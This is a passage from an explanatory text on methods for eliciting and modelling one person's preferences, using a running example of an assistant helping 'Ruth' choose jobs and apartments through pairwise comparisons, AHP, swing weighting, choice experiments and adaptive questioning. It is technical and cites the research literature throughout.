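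These figures assume that Ruth never gives an answer that contradicts her true order. In quicksort, another common procedure, one such answer can move a value several places. Quicksort picks one value as a pivot, compares all the others with it, and then sorts the winners and the losers separately. Suppose the pivot belongs in tenth place and Ruth mistakenly ranks her third most important value below it. That value is then sorted with the losers and never compared with the winners. Even if all her remaining answers are right, it finishes tenth, and the values that belong in fourth through tenth place each move up one.

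One remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is right 90% of the time, a sort that takes 65 questions has about a 0.1% chance of being free of errors. Asking each question three times raises that chance to 16% but takes 195 questions, more than comparing every pair once. Asking five times raises it to 57% and takes 325 questions. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) shows that no fixed number of repeats is enough as the list grows. About log n repeats per comparison would eliminate the errors, but the total number of questions then grows as n log² n, according to *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023). Better algorithms need only some multiple of n log n.

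Those results treat every comparison as equally error-prone, but people make most of their mistakes on pairs that are close together, where a mistake affects the ranking least. Maystre and Grossglauser proved in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (2015) that when answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the items are spread fairly evenly, one run of Quicksort leaves the average item only a few places from its correct position. The number of places depends on how noisy the answers are, not on the length of the list.

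They also found that repeated sorting works better if the program discards the sorted lists and fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the individual answers. A wrong answer then counts as one loss among many instead of permanently placing an item in the wrong half of the list. On data about 100 kinds of sushi, this was as accurate as methods that calculate the most informative next pair, once it had completed one full sort of slightly under 1,000 comparisons. It chose 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while the other methods took hours. In a simulation based on 6,120 animated images, repeated merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairing. The sushi answers came from 5,000 people, so some of the noise was disagreement between them, and one person's answers may be more consistent.

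Rating systems such as Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, work with any sequence of pairs. Every value starts with the same number of points, for example 1,500. The expected result for A against B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. After each answer, A gains K × (result − expected result) points and B loses the same number. The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a step size, often 32. If security has 1,600 points and excitement 1,400, security's expected result is 0.76, so with K = 32 it gains 8 points if it wins and loses 24 if it loses. Elo suits an assistant that collects occasional comparisons over several months, because it needs no refitting and gives old answers less and less weight. But the same 60 answers in a different order would give different ratings, so for a fixed set of answers it is better to fit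 the Bradley-Terry model to all of them at once.

Under any schedule, the pairs have to link all the items together. Nineteen pairs are enough to join 20 values in a chain, but the estimated gap between the two ends contains the errors of all 19 links. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) cites work that treats the comparisons as an electrical network, in which the error in the gap between two items corresponds to the resistance between two points. Adding a second route between the points lowers the resistance, and so the error. A few comparisons between distant parts of the list are therefore more useful than another round of questions about neighbours.

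### Asking "how many times more?"

As the choice between $101 and $100 showed, Bradley-Terry scores do not measure how much a person cares. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed between 1971 and 1975, people rate the strength of their preferences directly. They need to judge each pair only once, saying which item is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) through 3 (moderately more) and 5 (strongly more) to 9 (extremely more).

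R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describes how her family used the method to help her son choose a university. He judged the ambience of a place 7 times as important as its location, twice as important as its reputation and 3 times as important as its academics. To turn such judgements into weights, a program puts them in a matrix, along with their reciprocals (location gets 1/7 against ambience), and starts with equal weights. It multiplies each judgement in an item's row by the current weight of the item being compared with it, adds up the results to get the item's new weight, and rescales all the new weights to add up to 1. It repeats this until the weights stop changing, when they are the principal eigenvector of the matrix. Ambience got a weight of 0.49 and location 0.05.

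The son's answers were slightly inconsistent. He rated reputation and academics equally, but rated ambience twice as important as reputation and 3 times as important as academics. If all his judgements agreed, each round would multiply the weights by exactly 4, the number of items, before rescaling. The actual factor was about 4.06, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The consistency ratio divides the excess over 4 by the average excess for matrices of random judgements. His ratio was 0.02, and Saaty recommends re-examining the answers when it is well above 0.10.

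He then compared five universities in the same way on each of the four criteria, making 46 judgements in total. Northwestern came first with 0.387 and Swarthmore second with 0.270, although Swarthmore scored more than twice as high as Northwestern on both reputation and academics.

The main objection to the method is rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear raised it in 1983. Suppose Ruth gives equal weight to rent and quiet. The new apartment is 3 times as good on rent, and the garden apartment is 4 times as good on quiet. The method makes the scores on each criterion add up to 1. The new apartment therefore gets 0.75 for rent and 0.20 for quiet, an average of 0.475, and the garden apartment gets 0.25 and 0.80, an average of 0.525. Then an identical garden apartment becomes available. The scores on rent become 0.60,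 0.20 and 0.20, and those on quiet become 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44. The new apartment now leads each garden apartment by 0.36 to 0.32, because the two garden apartments split their points.

*The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviews 130 papers, 99 of them about the analytic hierarchy process. Defenders of the process reply that such reversals are rare, that people's preferences also shift when the options change, and that a new option can be a legitimate reason to reconsider. For example, someone who wants an unusual coat may lose interest after seeing a second one just like it on the rack. Defenders also offer an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that criterion. In Ruth's case, this gives the garden apartment 0.67 and the new one 0.63, with or without the copy. The ideal mode is the better default for an assistant,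 because a second garden apartment is no reason for Ruth to give up the first. If rarity matters to her, the assistant can record it as an attribute.

Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found that changing the number used for "more important" can reverse a ranking, even when no option is added. Astronauts had compared 20 features of a planned space station in pairs, saying only which was more important or that they were equal. NASA's manual coded "more important" as 2. Mazurek and Calvo took the first six features and tried other numbers. With 2 or 3, waste removal ranked above a table for the crew, but from 4 upwards the table ranked higher, though no astronaut had changed an answer. The consistency ratio was 0.08 in the original version, so a consistency check would not have flagged a problem. They proved that such reversals cannot happen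 if each weight is the geometric mean of its row (the nth root of the product of its n judgements), which is also easier to calculate.

### Signs that the ranking is failing

Cycles are the most obvious sign, but some of them are only noise. Even if Ruth's answers followed the fitted scores exactly, asking her once about each pair among security, caring and freedom would produce a cycle 22% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a test for cycles that noise cannot explain. If a person has one ordering with independent noise, and chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, they should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two proportions. The test measures the average shortfall from this across all sets of three items and compares it with the shortfall in answers simulated from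 a single noisy ordering. With ten answers per pair, it would detect only large departures from a single ordering.

When a person's choices contain more cycles than noise would explain, the person may be using more than one ordering. Most of Chawla and colleagues' results concern language models, but they also analysed human choices about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. A mixture of three orderings fitted these choices. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favoured high-status people such as doctors and executives. Those data pooled many people's choices. In one person's answers, the cycles more likely arise because she has one order of priorities at work and another at home. The assistant can test this by fitting separate scores for each domain and checking whether they predict new answers better than a single set does.

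A single item can also cause many of the violations. When the language model DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, 13.8% of the triples that included Denver broke the rule, compared with 5.7% overall. Counting violations for each item shows which question to reword. The assistant can also leave out one item at a time and refit the ranking. Without excitement, Ruth's other values have 13, 10 and 7 wins out of 20, so their order stays the same. If leaving out an item reorders the others, their relative order probably depends on comparisons with that item, and the assistant should compare them directly.

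When the items in a pair are very different, people sometimes switch criteria from one question to the next. Ruth might compare a knee operation with a donation by thinking about pain, and the donation with a better apartment by thinking about guilt. Cycles then occur mostly in comparisons between domains, and small changes of wording flip her answers. Thurstone's first requirement was to specify what the person is judging, so the question should name it, for example "Which would you regret losing more a year from now?" *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) recommends comparing similar items in clusters. An item that belongs to two neighbouring clusters can then link their scales.

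Finally, a score may have no finite estimate. If Ruth had never chosen excitement, lowering its score would always make her answers more probable, so the program would never reach a maximum. It would report an enormous negative score with an enormous standard error, or fail to finish. Fang and colleagues explain that finite scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Newman fixes this by giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. If Ruth chose security over excitement ten times out of ten and the assistant had no other data, the model would then predict a 94% chance of her choosing security again, instead of 100%.

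These repairs don't make the method practical for very long lists. Sorting 1,000 options takes up to 8,977 error-free answers, or about 25 hours at ten seconds each. A Bradley-Terry fit needs a separate score for every option, and Ruth's past answers provide none for an apartment listed this morning. Fang and colleagues describe an extension that calculates each option's score from its features. Developers use the same approach to train language models on people's choices between answers. The assistant can then predict Ruth's choice between two apartments she has never compared, if it has learned how much rent, quiet and commuting time each matter to her.

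## Measuring trade-offs between attributes

To find out how much of one attribute a person would give up for more of another, decision analysts, who help people and organisations with difficult choices, usually start with an additive model. It gives an option x the score

u(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, such as a 15-minute commute. The function vᵢ converts that level into a value, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The attribute's weight is wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1.

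Suppose Ruth is considering jobs that pay between $70,000 and $95,000, with commutes of 15 to 50 minutes each way, and that value rises in a straight line from the worst end of each range to the best. The hospital job ($90,000 and 50 minutes) then gets 0.80 for salary and 0 for commuting, while the clinic job ($82,000 and 15 minutes) gets 0.48 for salary and 1 for commuting. The hospital job scores higher overall only if salary has a weight above about 0.76.

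### Weights depend on the range

We can't find the weight just by asking Ruth how important salary is to her, because the answer depends on how much the salaries she is comparing differ. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary, but who would still turn down a job that paid 10 Finnish marks more than the others if it was worse in every other way. In an example from British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety, but safety should have little weight in their choice if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe.

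Swing weighting avoids the problem by asking about specific improvements, or swings, from the worst level to the best. Ruth's assistant would do it in four steps:

1. Describe a job with the worst level of everything, which here means $70,000 and a 50-minute commute.
2. Ask which improvement Ruth would choose if she could have only one: a raise to $95,000 or a cut in the commute to 15 minutes. She chooses the raise, so it scores 100.
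3. Ask how much the shorter commute is worth to her compared with the raise. She says 40% as much, so it scores 40.
4. Divide each score by the total. Salary gets 100/140 = 0.71 and commuting gets 40/140 = 0.29.

The hospital job now scores 0.71 × 0.80 = 0.57, and the clinic job scores 0.71 × 0.48 + 0.29 = 0.63, so the assistant should recommend the clinic. The shorter commute is worth 40% of a $25,000 raise, or $10,000 a year, which is about $286 for each minute saved. The recommendation would change if Ruth had scored the commute below 32, so if she hesitated between 30 and 40, the assistant should ask her again.

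Now suppose a recruiter tells Ruth about a job that pays $120,000, and the assistant widens the salary range to $70,000–$120,000. The salary swing is now $50,000. If Ruth still values the shorter commute at $10,000, which is 20% of that swing, the weights become 0.83 for salary and 0.17 for commute. If the assistant kept the old weights, it would treat the shorter commute as worth $20,000. It would then tell her to turn down the $90,000 hospital job for one near home that paid $72,000.

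People make the same mistake when they set weights themselves. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires when the range changed. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two other experiments, in which direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. An assistant can reduce the problem by stating the amounts of money and time in every question and storing the answer as an exchange rate, such as $286 a minute. It can then recalculate the weights whenever the range changes.

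It can also check the exchange rate by asking for it differently. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) describes trade-off weighting, in which the person adjusts one option until it is as good as another. Ruth would compare a job at $95,000 with a 50-minute commute to one at $70,000 with a 15-minute commute, and reduce the $95,000 until the two jobs were equally good to her. If she stopped at $80,000, the shorter commute would again be worth $10,000.

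The two answers often differ. Pöyhönen compared five weighting methods and found that they produced different weights, because people tend to use only the numbers that a method suggests. When Ruth's answers disagree, the assistant should show her both and let her reconsider. If she dislikes putting numbers on her feelings, it can use MACBETH, which lets her describe differences in words, from "very weak" to "extreme". Software then finds scores that fit her descriptions and points out any descriptions that contradict each other.

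### Curved values and gambles

The straight line for salary was a simplification, since the first few thousand dollars usually matter more than the last. To find the curve's shape, the assistant can ask Ruth which salary is halfway in value between $70,000 and $95,000, so that a raise from $70,000 to that salary would please her as much as a raise from that salary to $95,000. If she says $80,000, that salary gets a value of 0.5. The assistant can then ask the same question about the ranges on either side of $80,000.

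With this curve, the exchange rate depends on how much Ruth earns. If straight lines connect the three known points, she would accept a 50-minute commute instead of a 15-minute one for an extra $8,000 when earning $70,000, but would give up $12,000 for the shorter commute when earning $95,000.

These values are enough when Ruth knows what she will get. When outcomes are uncertain, her attitude to risk matters too, and analysts use multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. It extends the lottery question from the apartment example to several attributes. The assistant asks Ruth to choose between a guaranteed job with the best salary and the worst commute, and a gamble that gives her the best of both with probability p and the worst of both otherwise. The p at which she is indifferent is the weight for salary. She then answers the same question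 about a job with the best commute and the worst salary, which gives the weight for commute.

If the two probabilities add up to 1, the assistant can use an additive model. Suppose instead that Ruth says 0.6 for salary and 0.2 for commuting. The missing 0.2 goes on a term that multiplies the two utilities:

u = 0.6u_salary + 0.2u_commute + 0.2u_salary × u_commute

The extra term means that improving one attribute is worth more to her when the other is already good. Morton warns that many people find questions about gambles confusing and irrelevant, so an assistant should use these questions only for decisions in which risk is central, such as whether to have a knee operation.

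### When the parts do not add up

An additive model of several attributes also needs mutual preferential independence, meaning that the rate at which a person trades any two attributes does not depend on the level of a third. Ruth's job search could easily break this condition. The $10,000 she would pay for a shorter commute is based on her travelling five days a week. If both jobs let her work from home for three of those days, the shorter commute would save her 140 minutes a week instead of 350 and be worth about $4,000, so she should take the hospital job.

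The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives a simple warning sign, which is that people reply "it depends" when asked about a trade-off. Often the best fix is to find the broader aim behind the attributes. Morton's example is a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but doesn't much care about having both. She wants somewhere to exercise, so an analyst can replace the two attributes with access to a place to exercise. Ruth's assistant can likewise replace commute length and days on site with hours of travel per week.

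With only two attributes, the assistant can't vary a third, so it needs a different test of whether preferences are additive. Suppose a raise from $70,000 to $75,000 would exactly compensate Ruth for commuting 50 minutes instead of 30, and so would a raise from $80,000 to $86,000. Suppose the first raise would also exactly compensate her for commuting 30 minutes instead of 15. If her preferences are additive, the second raise must do so too. If she says it wouldn't, no choice of weights and curves can make the additive model fit her answers.

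Some attributes should be multiplied rather than added. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which are the years gained multiplied by a score for the quality of health during them. Adding the two would assign a benefit to perfect health that lasted no time. Other attributes should act as limits. If Ruth's knee rules out a fourth-floor apartment without an elevator, the assistant should remove such apartments before weighing other attributes, because no saving in rent would make up for the stairs.

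When a preference depends on context and no broader attribute can account for the difference, the assistant needs a conditional model. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues introduced one kind, the CP-net (conditional preference network), in 1999. It is a diagram with arrows from each attribute to the attributes whose preferred values depend on it, and a table of preferences for each attribute. Ruth's might record that she prefers an apartment near the station to one with parking if she works downtown, and the reverse if she works at the hospital. Each entry assumes that everything else is equal. People find such statements easy to give, but a CP-net does not record how strong each preference is, so it cannot determine how much extra rent Ruth would pay for parking. It also leaves many pairs of apartments unranked.

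A generalised additive model still uses numerical scores, but it adds up scores for small groups of attributes, which may overlap, instead of scores for single attributes. For Ruth's jobs, it could add a function of salary to a joint function of commute and days on site. With three levels of each attribute, the joint function needs nine values, while two separate functions would need six. The number of values grows quickly with group size, so it makes sense to group only the attributes for which Ruth has said "it depends".

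### Choosing the attributes

Morton suggests finding attributes by asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. The list should cover everything the person cares about but leave out anything on which the options don't differ. People often forget some of their own aims, so the assistant should also show Ruth two jobs that score the same and ask whether she prefers one. If she does, the list is missing an attribute.

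The opposite error is double counting. If the list includes both "short commute" and "time at home in the evening", a job near home gets credit twice for the same hour. Asking "why does that matter to you?" helps expose this. If Ruth wants a short commute only because it gives her free evenings, the list should include only one of the two. Attributes can rise and fall together without being duplicates. Large apartments tend to be expensive, for example, but size and rent both matter.

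Even a list without duplicates can distort the weights if it describes some objectives in more detail than others. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives divided into three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This bias was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

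Pöyhönen objected that such studies had drawn conclusions about individuals from group averages, but her own experiment found that individuals' weights changed too. She argued that people often choose numbers to show only the order of their preferences. Suppose the assistant splits Ruth's commute into travel time and crowding. Her scores for the two should still add up to about 40, for example 25 and 15. If she uses the numbers only to mark second and third place, she might say 40 and 30. The commute's share of the total weight then rises from 29% to 41%, although her preferences haven't changed. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes instead that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little.

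Under either explanation, the assistant can test for the bias by asking Ruth to score the whole commute, including the crowding, against the raise. If the parts add up to much more than the whole, it should show her the discrepancy. This may help, since Pöyhönen found that people who understood the method better were less biased. Most of her participants were students with no stake in the outcome, so people making real decisions may behave differently.

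The Government Analysis Function recommends a hierarchy when there are more than about seven attributes. The assistant first weights the attributes within each group, then compares the most valuable swing in one group with the most valuable swing in another. The same procedure can connect Ruth's five domains. With six attributes in each, she would make five comparisons per domain and four between domains, or 29 in all. If she valued the raise to $95,000 twice as much as a pain-free knee, the assistant could compare her work and health attributes, which it could not do with a separate scale for each domain.

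### Learning weights from choices

Swing weighting requires few answers, but each one is hard to give. In a discrete choice experiment, which market researchers call choice-based conjoint analysis, a person simply picks one of two or more invented options. Researchers describe each option by its levels on a few attributes, vary the levels from question to question, and work out the weights from the person's choices. The method is particularly common in health research, where *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) found 1,279 studies using it from 2018 to 2023.

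The theory, according to Soekhai (2021), in *Choice Modelling in Health*, goes back to Thurstone, and the economist Daniel McFadden later extended it. The usual version for a choice between two options is the logit model, which is the Bradley-Terry model with scores calculated from attributes. The score of one of Ruth's jobs would be:

V = β_salary × salary + β_commute × commute

The coefficients, written β, replace the weights. They apply per dollar or minute instead of to a whole swing, so they do not depend on the range.

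The researcher first chooses which questions to ask, a step known as experimental design. Five attributes with three levels each can describe 243 jobs, which form 29,403 pairs. Nobody can answer that many questions, so most researchers use a small, balanced selection. Soekhai, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, reviewed 301 studies and found that 89% did so. The attributes must vary independently across the questions. If every well-paid job in Ruth's questions were also permanent, the assistant could not tell which of the two attributes attracted her. Each question should also require giving something up, because choosing a job that is better in every way reveals nothing about trade-offs.

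A popular approach is the D-efficient design, in which a program looks for the set of questions that will give the most precise coefficient estimates overall. The program needs a rough guess at the coefficients, and a bad guess can produce a bad set of questions. Loria-Rebolledo, Watson and colleagues found in *Over 30 Years of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Health Economics* that most recent studies use these designs, but most of those do not report the guesses they used.

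A small selection of questions also limits which models the researcher can fit. With many designs, the researcher can estimate only the separate effect of each attribute, and so has to assume that preferences are additive. If Ruth's assistant suspects that the value of a short commute depends on the number of days on site, it has to include questions that vary both.

### From sixteen choices to an exchange rate

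Suppose the assistant asks Ruth 16 questions about jobs with commutes of 10, 30 or 50 minutes. In each one, job A pays more than job B but has a longer commute. The assistant asks about each combination below twice, with different salaries, and shows job A on the left in half the questions.

| Extra commute each way | Extra pay | Times Ruth chose the better-paid job | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
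| 20 minutes | $1,000 | 0 of 2 | 5% |
| 20 minutes | $4,000 | 1 of 2 | 32% |
| 20 minutes | $6,000 | 1 of 2 | 68% |
| 20 minutes | $9,000 | 2 of 2 | 95% |
| 40 minutes | $6,000 | 0 of 2 | 5% |
| 40 minutes | $9,000 | 1 of 2 | 32% |
| 40 minutes | $11,000 | 1 of 2 | 68% |
| 40 minutes | $14,000 | 2 of 2 | 95% |

As with the Bradley-Terry scores, a program finds the coefficients that make Ruth's answers most probable. They are 0.76 for each $1,000 of salary and −0.19 for each minute of commuting. To get the exchange rate, the assistant divides the commuting coefficient by the salary coefficient and ignores the minus sign: 0.19 / 0.76 = 0.25, or $250 a minute. The table shows the same rate, since Ruth's choices switch at around $5,000 for 20 minutes and $10,000 for 40.

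At this rate, the clinic's shorter commute is worth 35 × $250 = $8,750, slightly more than the $8,000 difference in pay. The model gives Ruth a 64% chance of choosing the clinic. But sixteen answers are not enough to settle the choice, because the 95% interval for the exchange rate runs from about $180 to $320 a minute, which includes the break-even rate of $229.

The assistant can add other attributes in the same way. If Ruth's choices gave a permanent contract a coefficient of 4.6, the contract would be worth 4.6 / 0.76, or about $6,000 a year, which would put the clinic well ahead. If an attribute's value does not rise in a straight line, the assistant can estimate a separate coefficient for each level, though this takes more answers.

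The coefficients also depend on how consistently a person answers. If Ruth were tired and answered half the questions at random, both coefficients would shrink towards zero. Their ratio would change much less, so exchange rates are safer to compare than coefficients, whether between people or between two sessions with the same person.

### Estimates for one person

Most choice experiments study groups. In the studies that Soekhai and colleagues reviewed, the median sample was 401 people and the median number of choices per person was 12, so a typical study has thousands of answers. Ruth's assistant would have only a dozen, and a logit model with five or six attributes often has no finite solution when fitted to so few answers, for the same reason that an option Ruth never chose had no finite Bradley-Terry score.

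Hierarchical Bayes, a standard method in market research, addresses this by combining her answers with other people's. It assumes that each person has their own coefficients and that these follow a bell curve across the population. A program starts with rough values and repeats two steps thousands of times. It draws plausible coefficients for each person, given their answers and the current bell curve, and then draws a plausible bell curve, given everyone's coefficients. The average of a person's draws is the estimate of that person's coefficients, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimate is.

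A simplified calculation for the exchange rate alone shows what this does to Ruth. Her own 16 answers point to $250 a minute, with a standard error of about $37. Suppose that among other pharmacists the average is $150 and the standard deviation is $60. The program weights each figure by one over its squared error:

(250/37² + 150/60²) / (1/37² + 1/60²) = 222

The combined estimate is $222 a minute. If Ruth had answered a quarter as many questions, her standard error would be about twice as large and the estimate would be about $190.

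At $222 a minute, the clinic's shorter commute is worth only $7,770, so including other people's answers would switch the assistant's recommendation to the hospital. Pulling estimates towards the population average makes them more accurate overall, but distorts them most for people with unusual preferences. If using the population average changes the recommendation, the assistant should ask Ruth more questions instead of deciding for her.

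### How much people can handle

Participants typically answer 8 to 16 questions, according to *Discrete Choice Experiments*, an explainer from ISPOR, a society for health economists. Soekhai and colleagues found that studies had a median of five attributes, although one had 21.

The number of attributes seems to deter people from responding to a survey more than the number of questions does. *Discrete Choice Experiment Response Rates* (Watson, Becker and de Bekker-Grob, 2017) combined the results of many health surveys to see which features went with low response rates. The blog Healthcare Economist reports that the 64 surveys sent by mail had an average response rate of 50.4%. Surveys with five or more attributes had lower response rates than those with two to four. The number of questions showed no clear pattern, since surveys with exactly eight had lower response rates than those with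 either fewer or more. Response rates were also higher when people could choose "neither".

These are comparisons between different surveys, not experiments. Becker notes in *Improving response rates to discrete choice experiments* that quality varies between surveys, and that researchers who know one part is difficult may simplify another. Response rates also don't show how carefully people answered. Ruth has a reason to finish because the assistant will act on her answers, but she may still lose concentration.

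People who face too many attributes may ignore some of them. Ruth might decide every question on salary and never look at the commute. The commute's coefficient would then be near zero, as it would if she didn't mind commuting, and the assistant might recommend a job 90 minutes away. If she ignored salary instead, the assistant would be dividing by a salary coefficient near zero, and each minute of commuting could appear to be worth thousands of dollars. One check is to include a question with an extreme trade-off, such as $500 more for an extra hour of travel each way. *Choice experiments in non-market value analysis* mentions another check, which is to ask people afterwards which attributes they paid attention to.

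The usual remedy is a partial-profile design, in which each question shows only some of the attributes and the person is asked to assume that the rest are the same for both options. With 12 attributes, Ruth might see four at a time. Each question is easier, but each attribute appears in only a third of them, so she would need 36 questions to see every attribute as often as in 12 full ones. Any two attributes would appear together in only about one question in 11, which makes it hard to detect whether her preference for one depends on the other. Ruth may also make her own assumptions about the missing attributes, for example that a job with a very high salary has long hours, even though she was told to treat the hours as equal.

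Long lists of decisions are a bigger problem than long lists of attributes. If Ruth answered 12 questions about each of 100 kinds of decision, she would make 1,200 choices, which would take ten hours at 30 seconds each. But some attributes recur across decisions. Half of the studies in Soekhai and colleagues' review included money, 44% included risk and 39% included time. The assistant could therefore apply the value Ruth puts on an hour of commuting to an hour in a waiting room, and ask one or two questions to check that it still holds.

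The assistant could also ask fewer uninformative questions if it chose each one after seeing Ruth's previous answers, because it could then concentrate on the trade-offs she finds difficult. The fitted model predicts half of her 16 answers with 95% confidence, so those answers added little to the others. A fixed list cannot avoid this because the assistant writes it before it has any information about her.

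## Choosing the next question and when to stop

In adaptive elicitation, a program chooses each question in light of the answers so far. Ruth's assistant would repeat four steps:

1. Keep a posterior, which is a set of probabilities for her possible preferences given her answers so far.
2. Score each candidate question by how useful its answer is likely to be.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
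4. Update the posterior, and stop if no further question is worth asking.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied this loop to the decision whether to have a prenatal test that carries a risk of miscarriage. Their model had 108 possible outcomes. They took the utilities that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study and used some women's answers to set the starting probabilities and the rest to test the program. The program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter limit on how bad its advice could be. The longest run took 16 questions.

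### One round of the loop

Suppose the assistant thinks each minute off Ruth's commute is equally likely to be worth $200 or $300 a year to her. It asks whether she would give up $8,750 a year to save 35 minutes each way, which is $250 a minute. She should say yes if her rate is $300 and no if it is $200, but she sometimes answers inconsistently. Based on the salary coefficient from her sixteen job choices, she would say yes about 80% of the time at the higher rate and 20% of the time at the lower one.

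She says yes. The assistant multiplies the probability of each rate by the chance of a yes at that rate, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for $300 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for $200. It then divides both numbers by their sum, 0.50, so that they add up to 1. The probability of $300 is now 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

To measure how much it has learned, the assistant uses entropy. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

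H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 0.72 bits when they are 80% and 20%. If Ruth had said no, the probabilities would have been 20% and 80%, which also gives 0.72 bits. The question's expected information gain is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, which the assistant can work out before asking.

A second question of the same quality would provide less information, with an expected gain of only 0.18 bits. Another yes would raise the probability of $300 to 94%, but a no would return it to 50%. The same calculation works for any number of possible preferences. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses it to choose pairwise questions during a conversation.

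### Learning about the person or improving the decision

A question can teach the assistant a lot about Ruth without helping it choose a job for her. Suppose the assistant starts again with three possible rates. The clinic job pays $8,000 less than the hospital job and saves 35 minutes each way.

| Ruth's rate per minute | Probability | Value of the time saved | Clinic's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
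| $150 | 20% | $5,250 | −$2,750 |
| $300 | 40% | $10,500 | +$2,500 |
| $400 | 40% | $14,000 | +$6,000 |

On average the clinic is ahead by $2,850, so without further questions the assistant would choose it. The assistant has time to ask one of two questions: whether Ruth would give up $12,000 a year for the shorter commute, or whether she would give up $8,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she answers without error.

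| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information | Worst-case regret after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you give up $12,000? | 0.97 bits | $0 | $2,500 |
| Would you give up $8,000? | 0.72 bits | $550 | $0 |

The $12,000 question has the higher information gain, because the chances of a yes and a no are nearly even (40% and 60%). But the assistant would choose the clinic either way. Even after a no, $300 is twice as likely as $150, and the clinic is still worth $750 more on average.

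Value of information is the expected utility of the best choice after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. There is a 20% chance that Ruth will say no to the $8,000 question. If she does, the assistant would switch to the hospital and spare her a loss of $2,750, so the question is worth 0.2 × $2,750 = $550.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse it is than the best option, and the assistant chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Before asking any questions, the assistant would choose the clinic, because its worst-case regret for Ruth is $2,750 and the hospital's is $6,000. If Ruth answered no to the $12,000 question, the hospital's worst-case regret would fall to $2,500, so the assistant would switch to it, even though the clinic is better on average. Asking the $8,000 question would remove all regret.

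In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) argue for minimax regret because good starting probabilities are hard to get and some clients want a guarantee. They tested their program on simulated car renters whose utility function had 150 unknown numbers. The program asked about the numbers that affected either the recommended car or the car that would make the recommendation look worst. In 80 questions, the worst-case regret of its recommendation fell from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2%. Always asking about the most uncertain number worked much less well, because many of those questions concerned cars that nobody could rent.

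The $8,000 question is the choice between Ruth's two jobs. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, proved a more general version. Suppose a program can show a person a few options and she will take her favourite. If she makes no mistakes, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about, whether the program uses value of information or minimax regret. The set is still close to the best one to ask about if she makes realistic mistakes.

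They also give a fast way to find a good set. The program starts with any small set of options and replaces each one with the option that would be the best recommendation if the person had picked the original. It repeats this until the set stops changing. With 506 options, an exact search for the most valuable question took two weeks, and this procedure took 0.05 seconds.

Value of information is the better score when Ruth has a decision to make now. But her assistant will also make decisions later. If another clinic offers her a job next month at $12,000 less than the hospital, the answer that had no value for today's decision will determine her choice. For a profile covering many domains, the assistant can use information gain, or average the value of information over a sample of decisions Ruth is likely to face.

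### Looking more than one question ahead

Sometimes no single question is worth asking, but two or three together are. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an abstract example, restated here with apartments. A city has six districts in a ring. Ruth would love two neighbouring districts (a utility of about 0.95 each) and dislike the other four (0.05), and each of the six possible pairs is equally likely. Six agencies each offer an apartment that is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring districts. A seventh offers an apartment in a suburb, with a utility of 0.75.

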